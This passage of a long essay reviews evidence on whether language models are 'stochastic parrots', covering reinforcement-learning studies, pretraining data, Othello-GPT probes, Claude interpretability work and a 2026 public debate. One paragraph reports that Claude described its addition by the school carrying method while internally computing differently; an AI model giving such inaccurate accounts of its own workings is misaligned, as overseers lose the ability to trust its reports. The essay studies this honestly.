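|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
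| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but did not widen the range of problems they could solve and often narrowed it. Finetuning on worked solutions from a stronger model did widen that range.

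A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does encourage correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it solved. Leaving out one unclear case, they found valid reasoning for five of six problems. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass every test.

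Another reply is that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA, where they did this work, later wrote that the gains eventually stalled, and tried sampling more answers per problem instead. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) traces the limit to groups of answers that are all wrong. The most useful problems for training are just outside the model's range, but on those problems the model produces no correct answer to reinforce. The paper proposes a curriculum that controls the order of the problems.

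*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 published models with the versions they had started from and divided each change in score into three parts: finishing more often within the length limit, being right more often when finished, and solving problems that the earlier version got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the earlier version solved, the third part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For one of the 20 models, a later version of ProRL, the whole gain on physics at the length limit used in its training came from finishing more often.

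This supports Yue and colleagues, but Yang's starting models were not base models. They had already learned to reason at length, many of them from a stronger model's solutions, so they may have had less to gain. The largest had 32 billion weights. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a much bigger training run than R1-Zero's, with about 25,000 sequences in every reinforcement learning step compared with 512. For the smaller models that outsiders could examine, most of the improvement came from using existing abilities more reliably, but those results don't rule out that larger runs teach a model more.

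### Starting a reply with "Okay"

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) obtained much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without changing any weights. They fixed the first two tokens of every reply and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the first token was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". This raised its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

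"Okay" contains no information about the problem, so the base model must already have been able to write the solutions. Longer replies don't explain the gain, because some other openings produced replies that were twice as long but scored below the base model's usual result. Reinforcement learning made the useful opening much more common. The two models' predictions on the same text differed most in the first two positions and little after that. At least for these problems, this is the kind of small change that the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts.

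The explanation is in Olmo's training data, which its developers publish. Late in pretraining, Olmo-3-7B learned from worked reasoning written by other models, and 83% of those texts began with "Okay". To test whether this mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of the data and repeated that part of the training. When a reply began with "Chicken", the model answered correctly 2.4% of the time without the edit and 37.2% with it. The model trained on the edited data did about as well when its reply began with "Okay".

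They then replaced "Question:" with "Okay," in short quiz texts. After "Okay", the retrained model wrote a new question instead of solving the one in the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 0.2%. The researchers had used the same starting weights, loss and order of data each time, so whether the model answered a question or added another depended on what had followed "Okay" in its training text.

### Which base models answer a bare question

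Liu and colleagues measured how often base models answer questions at all. They gave six models the 500 mathematics questions, first with nothing added and then in templates. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response answered the question, even incorrectly, or merely continued the text.

The three Qwen2.5 models answered every question when given the question alone. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's template. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which Liu and colleagues call "a nearly pure base model", answered least often without a template. The older view that a base model continues a question with more text therefore still fitted one of the largest base models available, but no longer Qwen2.5.

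For two Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics, a template was actively harmful. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Four solved examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen's own template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Solved examples had been the best way to get answers out of GPT-3, but here they lowered the score. Prompts that lower the starting score also make some reported gains from training look too large. With suitable practice questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40% whichever template it used. That is 32 points above its starting score with R1-Zero's template but only 7 above its starting score with the bare question, so most of the larger gain only recovers accuracy lost by using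 the template.

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. The developers had said they used question-and-answer pairs from their chat model's data, but not how they formatted them. If nothing separated each question from its answer, a question on its own would be the prompt that best matched the training text. Liu and colleagues also trained a small Llama model further on mathematical text and joined pairs, after which reinforcement learning improved it much more than it had improved the original model. This is weaker support for their explanation, because the extra mathematics could have helped as much as the format.

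### Questions and answers in the pretraining data

Developers now describe such data openly. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba used its earlier models to write trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in its pretraining data, in formats that included "question-answering" and "instructions". *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes adding data styled like finetuning examples in the later stages of pretraining, including a set for following general instructions. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens for the model, partly by turning web pages into questions with answers.

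*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that one of NVIDIA's finetuning-style mathematics datasets made up 4.1% of the training mix, and one of its general ones made up 1.5%. By comparison, question-and-answer forums and FAQ pages together made up little more than 1% of the ordinary web text that Wettig and colleagues had sorted.

Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text, but they noticed that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A developer that collects recent web pages can therefore train a base model on chatbot replies without intending to.

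These accounts show that the data changed, but not that the change made base models answer questions. An experiment in *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company PleIAs and several universities, comes closer to showing that. The paper describes SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, generated mostly from Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained a model with about 600 million weights on SYNTH and two otherwise identical models on other data, one on Wikipedia itself and one on educational PDFs.

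All three models learned by predicting the next token, but only the one trained on SYNTH followed instructions and answered in the required format without finetuning or reinforcement learning. The other two could not produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions until the researchers finetuned them. Even then, they scored 16 to 17 points lower than the SYNTH model on multiple-choice tests, so SYNTH had taught more than a format. The models were small, and the result may not fully carry over to large ones.

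The objective mismatch therefore depends on the training text as well as the objective. Adding questions with replies to that text raises the share of documents in which an answer follows a question. If nearly every document has that form, a model can learn to answer questions from prediction alone.

A base model that answers questions may still answer them badly. A fifth of the questions in SYNTH are designed to call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious reply, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything confidently. A base model that answers plain questions may also fail when the prompt is in a chatbot's format. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompt contained the special markers that separate turns in a chat.

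Finetuning's role has also partly shifted to the pretraining data. The models that wrote SYNTH's questions and answers had learned from a leading chatbot's output, so the new model learned somebody's choices about what makes a good reply before any finetuning began. This complicates the octopus argument, because Bender and Koller made an exception for reading-comprehension data that people had annotated. Much of the new data has the same layout, but a model wrote it, and it is unclear whether their exception covers such data. A system called a "base model" may therefore not be the pure text predictor they had in mind.

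## Othello-GPT, Claude 3.5 Haiku and invented languages: tests of the parrot claim

Calling a language model a stochastic parrot can mean several things, some of which experiments can test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) singles out a "strong" version of the claim, which is that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, are enough to explain whatever a model writes.

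Bender and colleagues, who coined the phrase, need not hold this version, because a model could work "without any reference to meaning" while its probabilities still depended on elaborate, abstract rules. But they also denied in their 2021 paper that a language model's text draws on any model of the world, and researchers can check that claim by looking inside the network.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

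In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed many times since the players placed them.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. Each record was only a list of squares, and the network had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The researchers did not give it the rules, the layout of the board or the colours of the discs. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves.

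Before training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time. After training, the rate was 0.01%. To check that the network had not just memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy predicted an illegal move 0.02% of the time on sequences absent from its training data.

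Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. After each move, every layer of Othello-GPT produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separate classifier that predicts from these numbers whether a particular square is empty, black or white. The researchers trained the probe on some games, using the correct answers, and tested it on others. If it predicts the squares in the test games well, the activations must contain information about the board.

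However, a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves. To check for this, Li and colleagues ran the same probes on a network with random weights, whose activations also carry some information about the moves. They used linear probes, which only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, and two-layer probes, which can combine the activations in more complicated ways. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate at any layer.

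| Probe | Random weights | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The two-layer probe classified almost every square correctly from the activations of the network trained on random legal games. When the network had random weights, the two-layer probe did barely better than the linear probe, so it was not computing the board on its own. Training must have put most of the information about the board into the activations.

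The network trained on championship games represented the board less accurately, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. It learned from far fewer games, 80% of a set of about 140,000, and expert players choose only some of the legal moves. The quality of the world model a network learns seems to depend heavily on its data.

A network could also contain information that it never uses. To test this, Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations partway through the calculation until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. They left the list of moves unchanged. If Othello-GPT used its internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position.

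If the altered position had eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's eight most probable moves and counted one error for each illegal move among them and one for each legal move missing. The network's predictions in 1,000 test cases, scored against the altered position, averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. Each illegal move included leaves out a legal one, so any case with errors has at least two, which means at least 94% of the edited cases had none.

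In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced a position that no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is very hard to explain as the model having learned only which moves tend to follow which, because no game in the training data could have led to such a position.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. Li and colleagues had looked for black and white, but Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This suits its task of predicting moves for each player in turn, because the rules are the same for both. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the best was right 99.6% of the time.

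A linear probe can do little calculation of its own, so this is stronger evidence that the network itself keeps track of the board. It also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a fixed list of numbers, the direction for "mine", to the activations at each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine"

Here α sets the size of the change. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when the researchers switched a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

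Nanda and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut. From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough to find them. Yet editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its late-game moves as expected, which suggests that it uses both the board and the shortcut.

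In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board's layout, and that the features they learned were very similar across models.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that a network trained only to predict sequences cannot form a model of what produced them. It also bears on Bender and Koller's argument that linguistic form alone provides no link to anything outside language, because the network recovered a board it never received from the list of moves. But the moves completely determine an Othello position, whereas nobody can work out what a coconut looks like from messages about catapults. Othello-GPT also has no link between the squares it represents as "mine" and actual discs on a table. It learned one simple game from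 millions of examples, so it is weak evidence about how much of the world a chatbot represents.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic chatbot that people were using. Individual units in such a network usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model that approximates Claude's calculations with 30 million "features". A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as the word "rabbit" or a question about opposites. The researchers traced how the features affected one another, then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activity in Claude.

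Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Because Claude writes one token at a time, the researchers had expected it to start the second line without an ending in mind and look for a rhyme only when it got there.

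When the researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, Claude wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making the change at any other token had no effect on the last word, which is good evidence that Claude selected the ending at the line break.

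They repeated this with 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. Claude ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without an injection Claude's second line ended in "night". With "rabbit" injected, the line became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." In another poem, the same injection produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent something about the animal as well as the word.

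The planned ending also influenced the words before it. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features made the word "like" more probable, which set up a comparison that could end with "rabbit". With those features suppressed, Claude's wording changed to suit "habit". Learning to predict text could well encourage such planning, because a poet who has a rhyme in mind chooses the earlier words to lead up to it, and a model that guesses the rhyme early can predict those words better.

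This result counts against the description of a model as "haphazardly" stitching words together, and supports Piantadosi and Hill's guess that large models do some implicit planning. But a plan to end a line with "rabbit" concerns the form of the text. It doesn't show that Claude wanted to tell anyone anything about rabbits, so it doesn't refute the 2021 paper's claim about communicative intent. The experiment also can't show whether the planning came from pretraining, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finetuned model.

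Some of the other experiments deal more directly with which words occur together. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that most of the features they identified as multilingual were active in all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found with an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in each language. The three prompts share almost no words, so the model must have been using something more abstract than the words themselves.

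In other cases, Claude used abstract steps and simple associations together. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became "Sacramento". But they also found that a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, the kind of association the strong parrot claim describes, contributed to the original answer.

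Claude's account of its own arithmetic looks more like parroting than the arithmetic does. To add 36 and 59, it estimated the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

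Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. In the rest, either the tools missed them or Claude did not plan. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of Claude, so the changes they made to Claude itself are the best evidence. These examples refute the claim that surface patterns explain everything Claude writes, but they don't show how often it plans or reasons in steps.

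### Rules for languages nobody speaks

Zimmerman and colleagues tested the strong claim without looking inside any model. They wrote rules whose correct results would be very unlikely in ordinary text, described the rules in English, and gave no examples of correct output. If a model follows such a rule, familiar word patterns can't be the whole explanation, because those patterns make a different output more likely.

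One pair of rules in the prompt requires the model to add a second, irrelevant verb to each main verb and to end the added verb in "-qw". An invented example is "The baker opened meltqw the shop." The letters "qw" rarely occur together in English, and a verb next to "opened" would normally have something to do with bakers, shops or opening.

A model could follow this rule while staying close to ordinary English by adding a closely related verb, such as "unlockqw". The second version of the rule therefore also requires the added verb to be unrelated to the first and feel random. Zimmerman and colleagues compared the two verbs in each pair using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for words with similar uses and close to 0 for unrelated words. They predicted that similarity would be lower under the second version than under the first.

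They tested five model settings: GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without written-out reasoning, an instruction-tuned OLMo 2, and the base model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Each setting produced 50 outputs for every task. All five produced some double verbs, and the similarity fell as predicted in all five. The models were less consistent about adding "-qw", and marked fewer verbs correctly under the second version, perhaps because it requires more at once.

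The models probably weren't trained on these tasks. The researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated texts.

Another possible explanation is that models tend to repeat odd strings in the prompt. To check this, Zimmerman and colleagues compared three tasks. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second listed rare letter pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table gives, for each task, the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the rare list.

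| Model | Ordinary story | English story, rare pairs in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 base model | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen3's figure of 7.6% is low because its output included reasoning in English. Without that text, the figure was 62.9%. Seeing the rare pairs had a small effect on every model, but the instruction to use them had a much larger effect in four of the five settings. The Llama base model used slightly more rare pairs in the new language than in an ordinary story, but the difference between its new-language stories and its English stories with the pairs in the prompt could easily be due to chance.

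The hardest tasks required translation between two invented systems. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first system but the future tense in the second, where "-jx" marked the past, so a model that copied the endings would change the meaning. The task combined about 15 such rules. A harder version had about 17, and its answers were mostly digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt.

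On the easier translation, every model's output was closer to the correct answer than random strings were. This is weak evidence, since a model might achieve it by copying pieces of the prompt. The models differed much more clearly on the harder version. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama had 0. Qwen3 without reasoning did far worse, but still better than random strings. With reasoning, it occasionally produced exactly the right answer. This is the study's best evidence against the parrot claim, because copying or lucky word associations would almost never satisfy so many rules at once.

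Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the strong hypothesis is inadequate even for base models. The evidence is good for the finetuned models but much weaker for Llama, the base model, which passed the verb test but failed the harder translation and barely responded to the new language. Its low scores are also hard to interpret, because a base model given no examples may fail a task it could do with a better prompt.

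The paper describes the study as an existence proof and "not evidence of human-equivalent understanding". The study examined only outputs, so it can't show what happened inside a model when it followed a rule, or whether a model that failed didn't represent the rule or just couldn't apply it. Models did worst when they had to express familiar functions in unfamiliar symbols, so surface patterns still strongly influenced what they wrote.

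The experiments by Zimmerman and colleagues count against a narrow version of the parrot claim, which predicts that a model will stay close to familiar combinations of tokens. A defender of the claim could reply that following a new instruction is itself a pattern learned from text. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that everything in their experiments is pattern matching if patterns at any level of abstraction count, but that broader version of the claim would be compatible with any result.

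### Shortcuts and inconsistent answers

Older models sometimes behaved as the strong claim predicts. Google's BERT scored 77% on a test of whether it could follow an argument, only three points below people with no training in the task. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were suspicious of this score because the questions required knowledge of the world that the test didn't supply.

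Each question gave a claim and a reason, and the model had to pick the assumption that connected them. In one example, the claim was that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason was that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption was that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one was that they all do.

Niven and Kao found that the wording often contained clues to the answer. In 64% of the questions, only one of the two assumptions contained the word "not", and choosing that one was right 61% of the time. Other common words also helped. When they trained BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or reason needed to follow the argument, it still scored up to 71%.

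They then added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the other assumption became correct. Each clue now pointed to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%, the same as guessing. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". A version of the strong claim was right for this model and this test. But BERT was much smaller than current models and was finetuned on only 1,210 of these questions, so the result is weak evidence about how current models answer.

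Current models still make surprising mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these models on 544 prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers used only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original version.

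The study measured how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it would be right on all of 16 tries, four at each of the four versions in a family of problems. The table gives results for the five best models and two of Anthropic's.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
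| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models averaged about 97% on one try but 86% when all 16 tries had to be correct. Some drop is unavoidable under the stricter standard. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, all 16 would succeed only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did better because their mistakes clustered on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts it got right only sometimes.

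These failures don't usually mean that a model lacks the ability in question. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistake had mistakes in only one of the four versions, and the model solved the other three every time. Different models tended to fail on the same version, so some versions may just have been harder, though the uneven results might also suggest that the models rely on superficial details, since all four versions call for the same skill.

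The strong parrot claim is about text, but most of the mistakes have little to do with which words occur together. Kelly and colleagues had another model classify the wrong answers, and it classified 73% as errors in visual perception, such as miscounting overlapping objects like keys on a ring.

The claim fits another group of mistakes much better. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model responded to a familiar version of the question instead of the one in the prompt. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after the researchers had changed the riddle's key condition. As with the invented languages, the usual continuation differed from the correct answer to the prompt, but here the model gave the usual continuation. These mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers, even though the researchers had chosen questions likely to cause errors. They show that current models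 sometimes fall back on familiar text, but not that the models normally do.

People make similar mistakes. One candidate question asked about an event that never happened, and three of the four human testers named a real treaty.

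## The 2026 dispute over calling chatbots next-token predictors

Public arguments about chatbots usually start from how developers build the models, rather than from experiments like these. In June 2025 the writer Tyler Austin Harper argued in The Atlantic that large language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". He wrote that they produce text by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". *AI and the Man Behind the Curtain*, a blog post that quotes this remark, calls the idea an oversimplification that still captures the main point.

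In the extracts in Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'*, Harper has a practical aim and objects to Meta's idea of giving people AI friends. He cites a survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, thought AI would make the United States better, and he treats the public's suspicion as something to build on.

Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument that Harper had described a base model, and that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning make today's chatbots something else. She calls the phrase "next-token predictor" "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but mislead educated readers.

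Her other argument is about what the systems can do. While she was writing, Claude was changing the code of a video game for her. The game crashed, and she told Claude about a screenshot of the error on her desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message and fixed the fault. For one reader, though, a Claude model introduced bugs that took so long to find that using it saved no time. In any case, Harper could accept that Claude repaired the game and still deny that it had thought about the problem.

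Piper overstates what finetuning adds. She writes that almost all of the intelligent behaviour of AI comes from work done after pretraining, and that a base model can't perceive an instruction as an instruction. But three handwritten rules were enough to get relevant answers from Llama-2-7B, and several newer base models answer plain questions without any finetuning. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan (2025) credits prediction with much more, arguing that the models learned language through it, although base models "make lousy conversationalists".

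Piper also asks how a system that only gives the most likely next token could write a very unlikely sentence on request. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the probabilities depend on the prompt, and a surprising sentence is a likely reply to a request for one. Still, finetuning does seem to help. In Lupyan's preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggled to write meaningless ones. The models learned to separate grammar from meaning after finetuning on a small set of ordinary instructions, which contained no examples of judging grammar.

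### What "predict" means after finetuning

A reader of Piper's column objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that finetuning only "shifts the distribution of predictions". The reader is right about the output, since Claude and GPT-2 both give a probability for each possible next token. Finetuning changes these probabilities but adds no separate part that decides what to say. Specialists still use the description. For example, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token.

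However, finetuning changes what the model's probabilities estimate. After pretraining, a 21% probability for an answer is an estimate of how often an answer comes next on similar pages, and anyone with enough of those pages can check it. After finetuning on demonstrations, it is still an estimate of how often an answer comes next, but in text written by people such as OpenAI's labelers.

Reinforcement learning breaks the connection. In an example with invented probabilities and scores, a prompt has only two possible replies. The supervised model gives the short one a probability of 30% and the long one 70%, and the reward model scores the short one 0.1 higher. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, and leaving out the pretraining term, the formula for the best possible solution multiplies the odds of the short reply by about 148.

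| | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|
| How often labelers would write it | 30% | 70% |
| How often labelers would prefer it to the other | 52% | 48% |
| Probability after ideal reinforcement learning | 98% | 2% |

The 98% is how often the model will give the short reply, not an estimate of how often people write or prefer it. Researchers call such a set of probabilities a policy because it governs what a system does. Othello-GPT's probabilities estimated which moves came next in its game records. If someone trained it further with a reward for winning, it would still give a probability for each square, but that would be how likely it was to play there itself.

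Real training stops short of this ideal, and one could still say that a chatbot predicts what the Assistant would write, which is close to how Marks and colleagues describe it. But the Assistant's reply doesn't exist until the model produces it, so there is nothing to compare the prediction with.

Piper's argument is stronger than Harper's on this point. A chatbot's probabilities are not estimates of which word is likely to come next in some body of text. But her reader is right that the chatbot is still the same kind of network with the same kind of output, and that most of what it knows comes from pretraining.

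### Why one token at a time is not much of a limit

Calling something "just" a next-token predictor suggests that it can't look further ahead. But the probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The equation holds for any source of text, including a novelist. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) therefore treats writing a document token by token as statistically equivalent to producing it whole. The paper also proves that if a test can tell a model's next k tokens from real text, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. Training that keeps lowering the loss therefore pushes the model towards longer coherent passages, even though training scores one token at a time. This fits the finding that Claude chose the rhyme "rabbit"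 before it began the line.

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each token becomes input to the next calculation. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite a proof that a transformer can solve more kinds of problem when it writes intermediate steps than when it has to answer at once. They think "stochastic parrot" suited models that had only been through pretraining, but want people to stop using it for reasoning models, because these can find mistakes in their own text and try again. They still regard reasoning models as poorly grounded and prone to common-sense errors.

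How far to reduce a system to its output is partly a matter of choice. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why someone hard-nosed would stop at tokens, when the hardware only multiplies and adds numbers. It answers that "next-token predictor" is a better description than "number cruncher" because the training objective concerns tokens. If the objective matters that much, changing it should change the description. A model that developers have rewarded for whole replies would then be more than a token predictor, which is close to Piper's view.

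### Alexander's argument about levels

In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander is willing to grant the complaint that finetuning is only a layer on top of prediction, because he thinks the whole argument confuses what shaped a system with how it works. Evolution shaped people by selecting for survival and reproduction, but someone doing long division isn't thinking about reproducing. Similarly, we can't tell what calculations a trained network performs from the fact that it was trained on next-token prediction.

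His main example is a task that really is next-token prediction. When Claude writes text in lines of fixed width, it has to predict where each line will break. Nobody could have worked out from the training objective how it does this. Anthropic's researchers found that it represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a helix in a six-dimensional space, and makes comparisons by rotating such curves.

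Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* shows the confusion Alexander has in mind when it claims that people understand language models "perfectly well" because the programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a working one in 200 lines of Python. Those lines specify how to train and run a network. They contain nothing about helices or line breaks, which appear only in the weights after training, and researchers are still working out what the weights do.

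Alexander also draws on predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting what the senses will register next and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. He concludes that people are next-token predictors in the same sense that AI is, with sense data in place of tokens.

The comparison with the brain is less secure. Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain works, while next-token prediction is known to be how developers train language models. Alexander calls the analogy "very close (not exact)" and says his account of how a child learns addition is oversimplified. People also act on the world and see what happens, while a model's predictions during pretraining don't change the text it reads. One commenter on the post objects that people generate sentences and evaluate them before speaking, but this objection is weaker because chatbots also generate text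 and reasoning models can check their own drafts.

If brains and language models learn in such a similar way, one might expect them to make similar mistakes. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes word problems about a man picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of them were small. In 2025 the researchers found that every model they tested did substantially worse on such variations than on the original problems. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The kiwi result comes from older models, and the best ones in late 2026 answer about 97% of easy but tricky questions correctly. But a shared learning principle can't explain whatever difference remains between models and people.

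The comparison also leaves out the main point of the octopus story, which is that sense data come from the coconut itself, while text comes from people who write about coconuts. Alexander says he will deal with the difference between tokens and sense data elsewhere. His argument about levels holds without the brain comparison, because the example from evolution shows that a training objective doesn't settle how a system works. As another Astral Codex Ten commenter notes, this removes one reason for denying that AI is intelligent but doesn't show that it is.

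### Which parrot claim is in dispute

The participants often attack and defend different claims. The LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven of these claims and gives a verdict on each.

| Version | What it asserts | Verdict in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model only records which tokens tend to follow which | Dead |
| Optimization-artifact | Its skill is brittle pattern-matching | Ill or dead |
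| Unreasoning | It has the wrong kind of internal process to count as reasoning | Ill or dead |
| Frozen | It can't really change its beliefs | Dead |
| Teleological | It has no goals of its own | Ill |
| Social normative | Nobody can hold it to what it says | Caged and unkillable |
| Spiritual | It lacks some ingredient that no computation can supply | Unkillable |

Harper's claim that the models write "not by thinking" belongs with the unreasoning version. Piper's story about the video game is evidence against the brittle version. Her reader's point about the output isn't on the list, because a system could reason perfectly and still give its answer as token probabilities. Bender's concern with accountability is the social version, which better software can't refute. The post calls this version "caged" because it concerns a model's standing among people who are accountable for what they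 say, so it doesn't show that a model can't reason.

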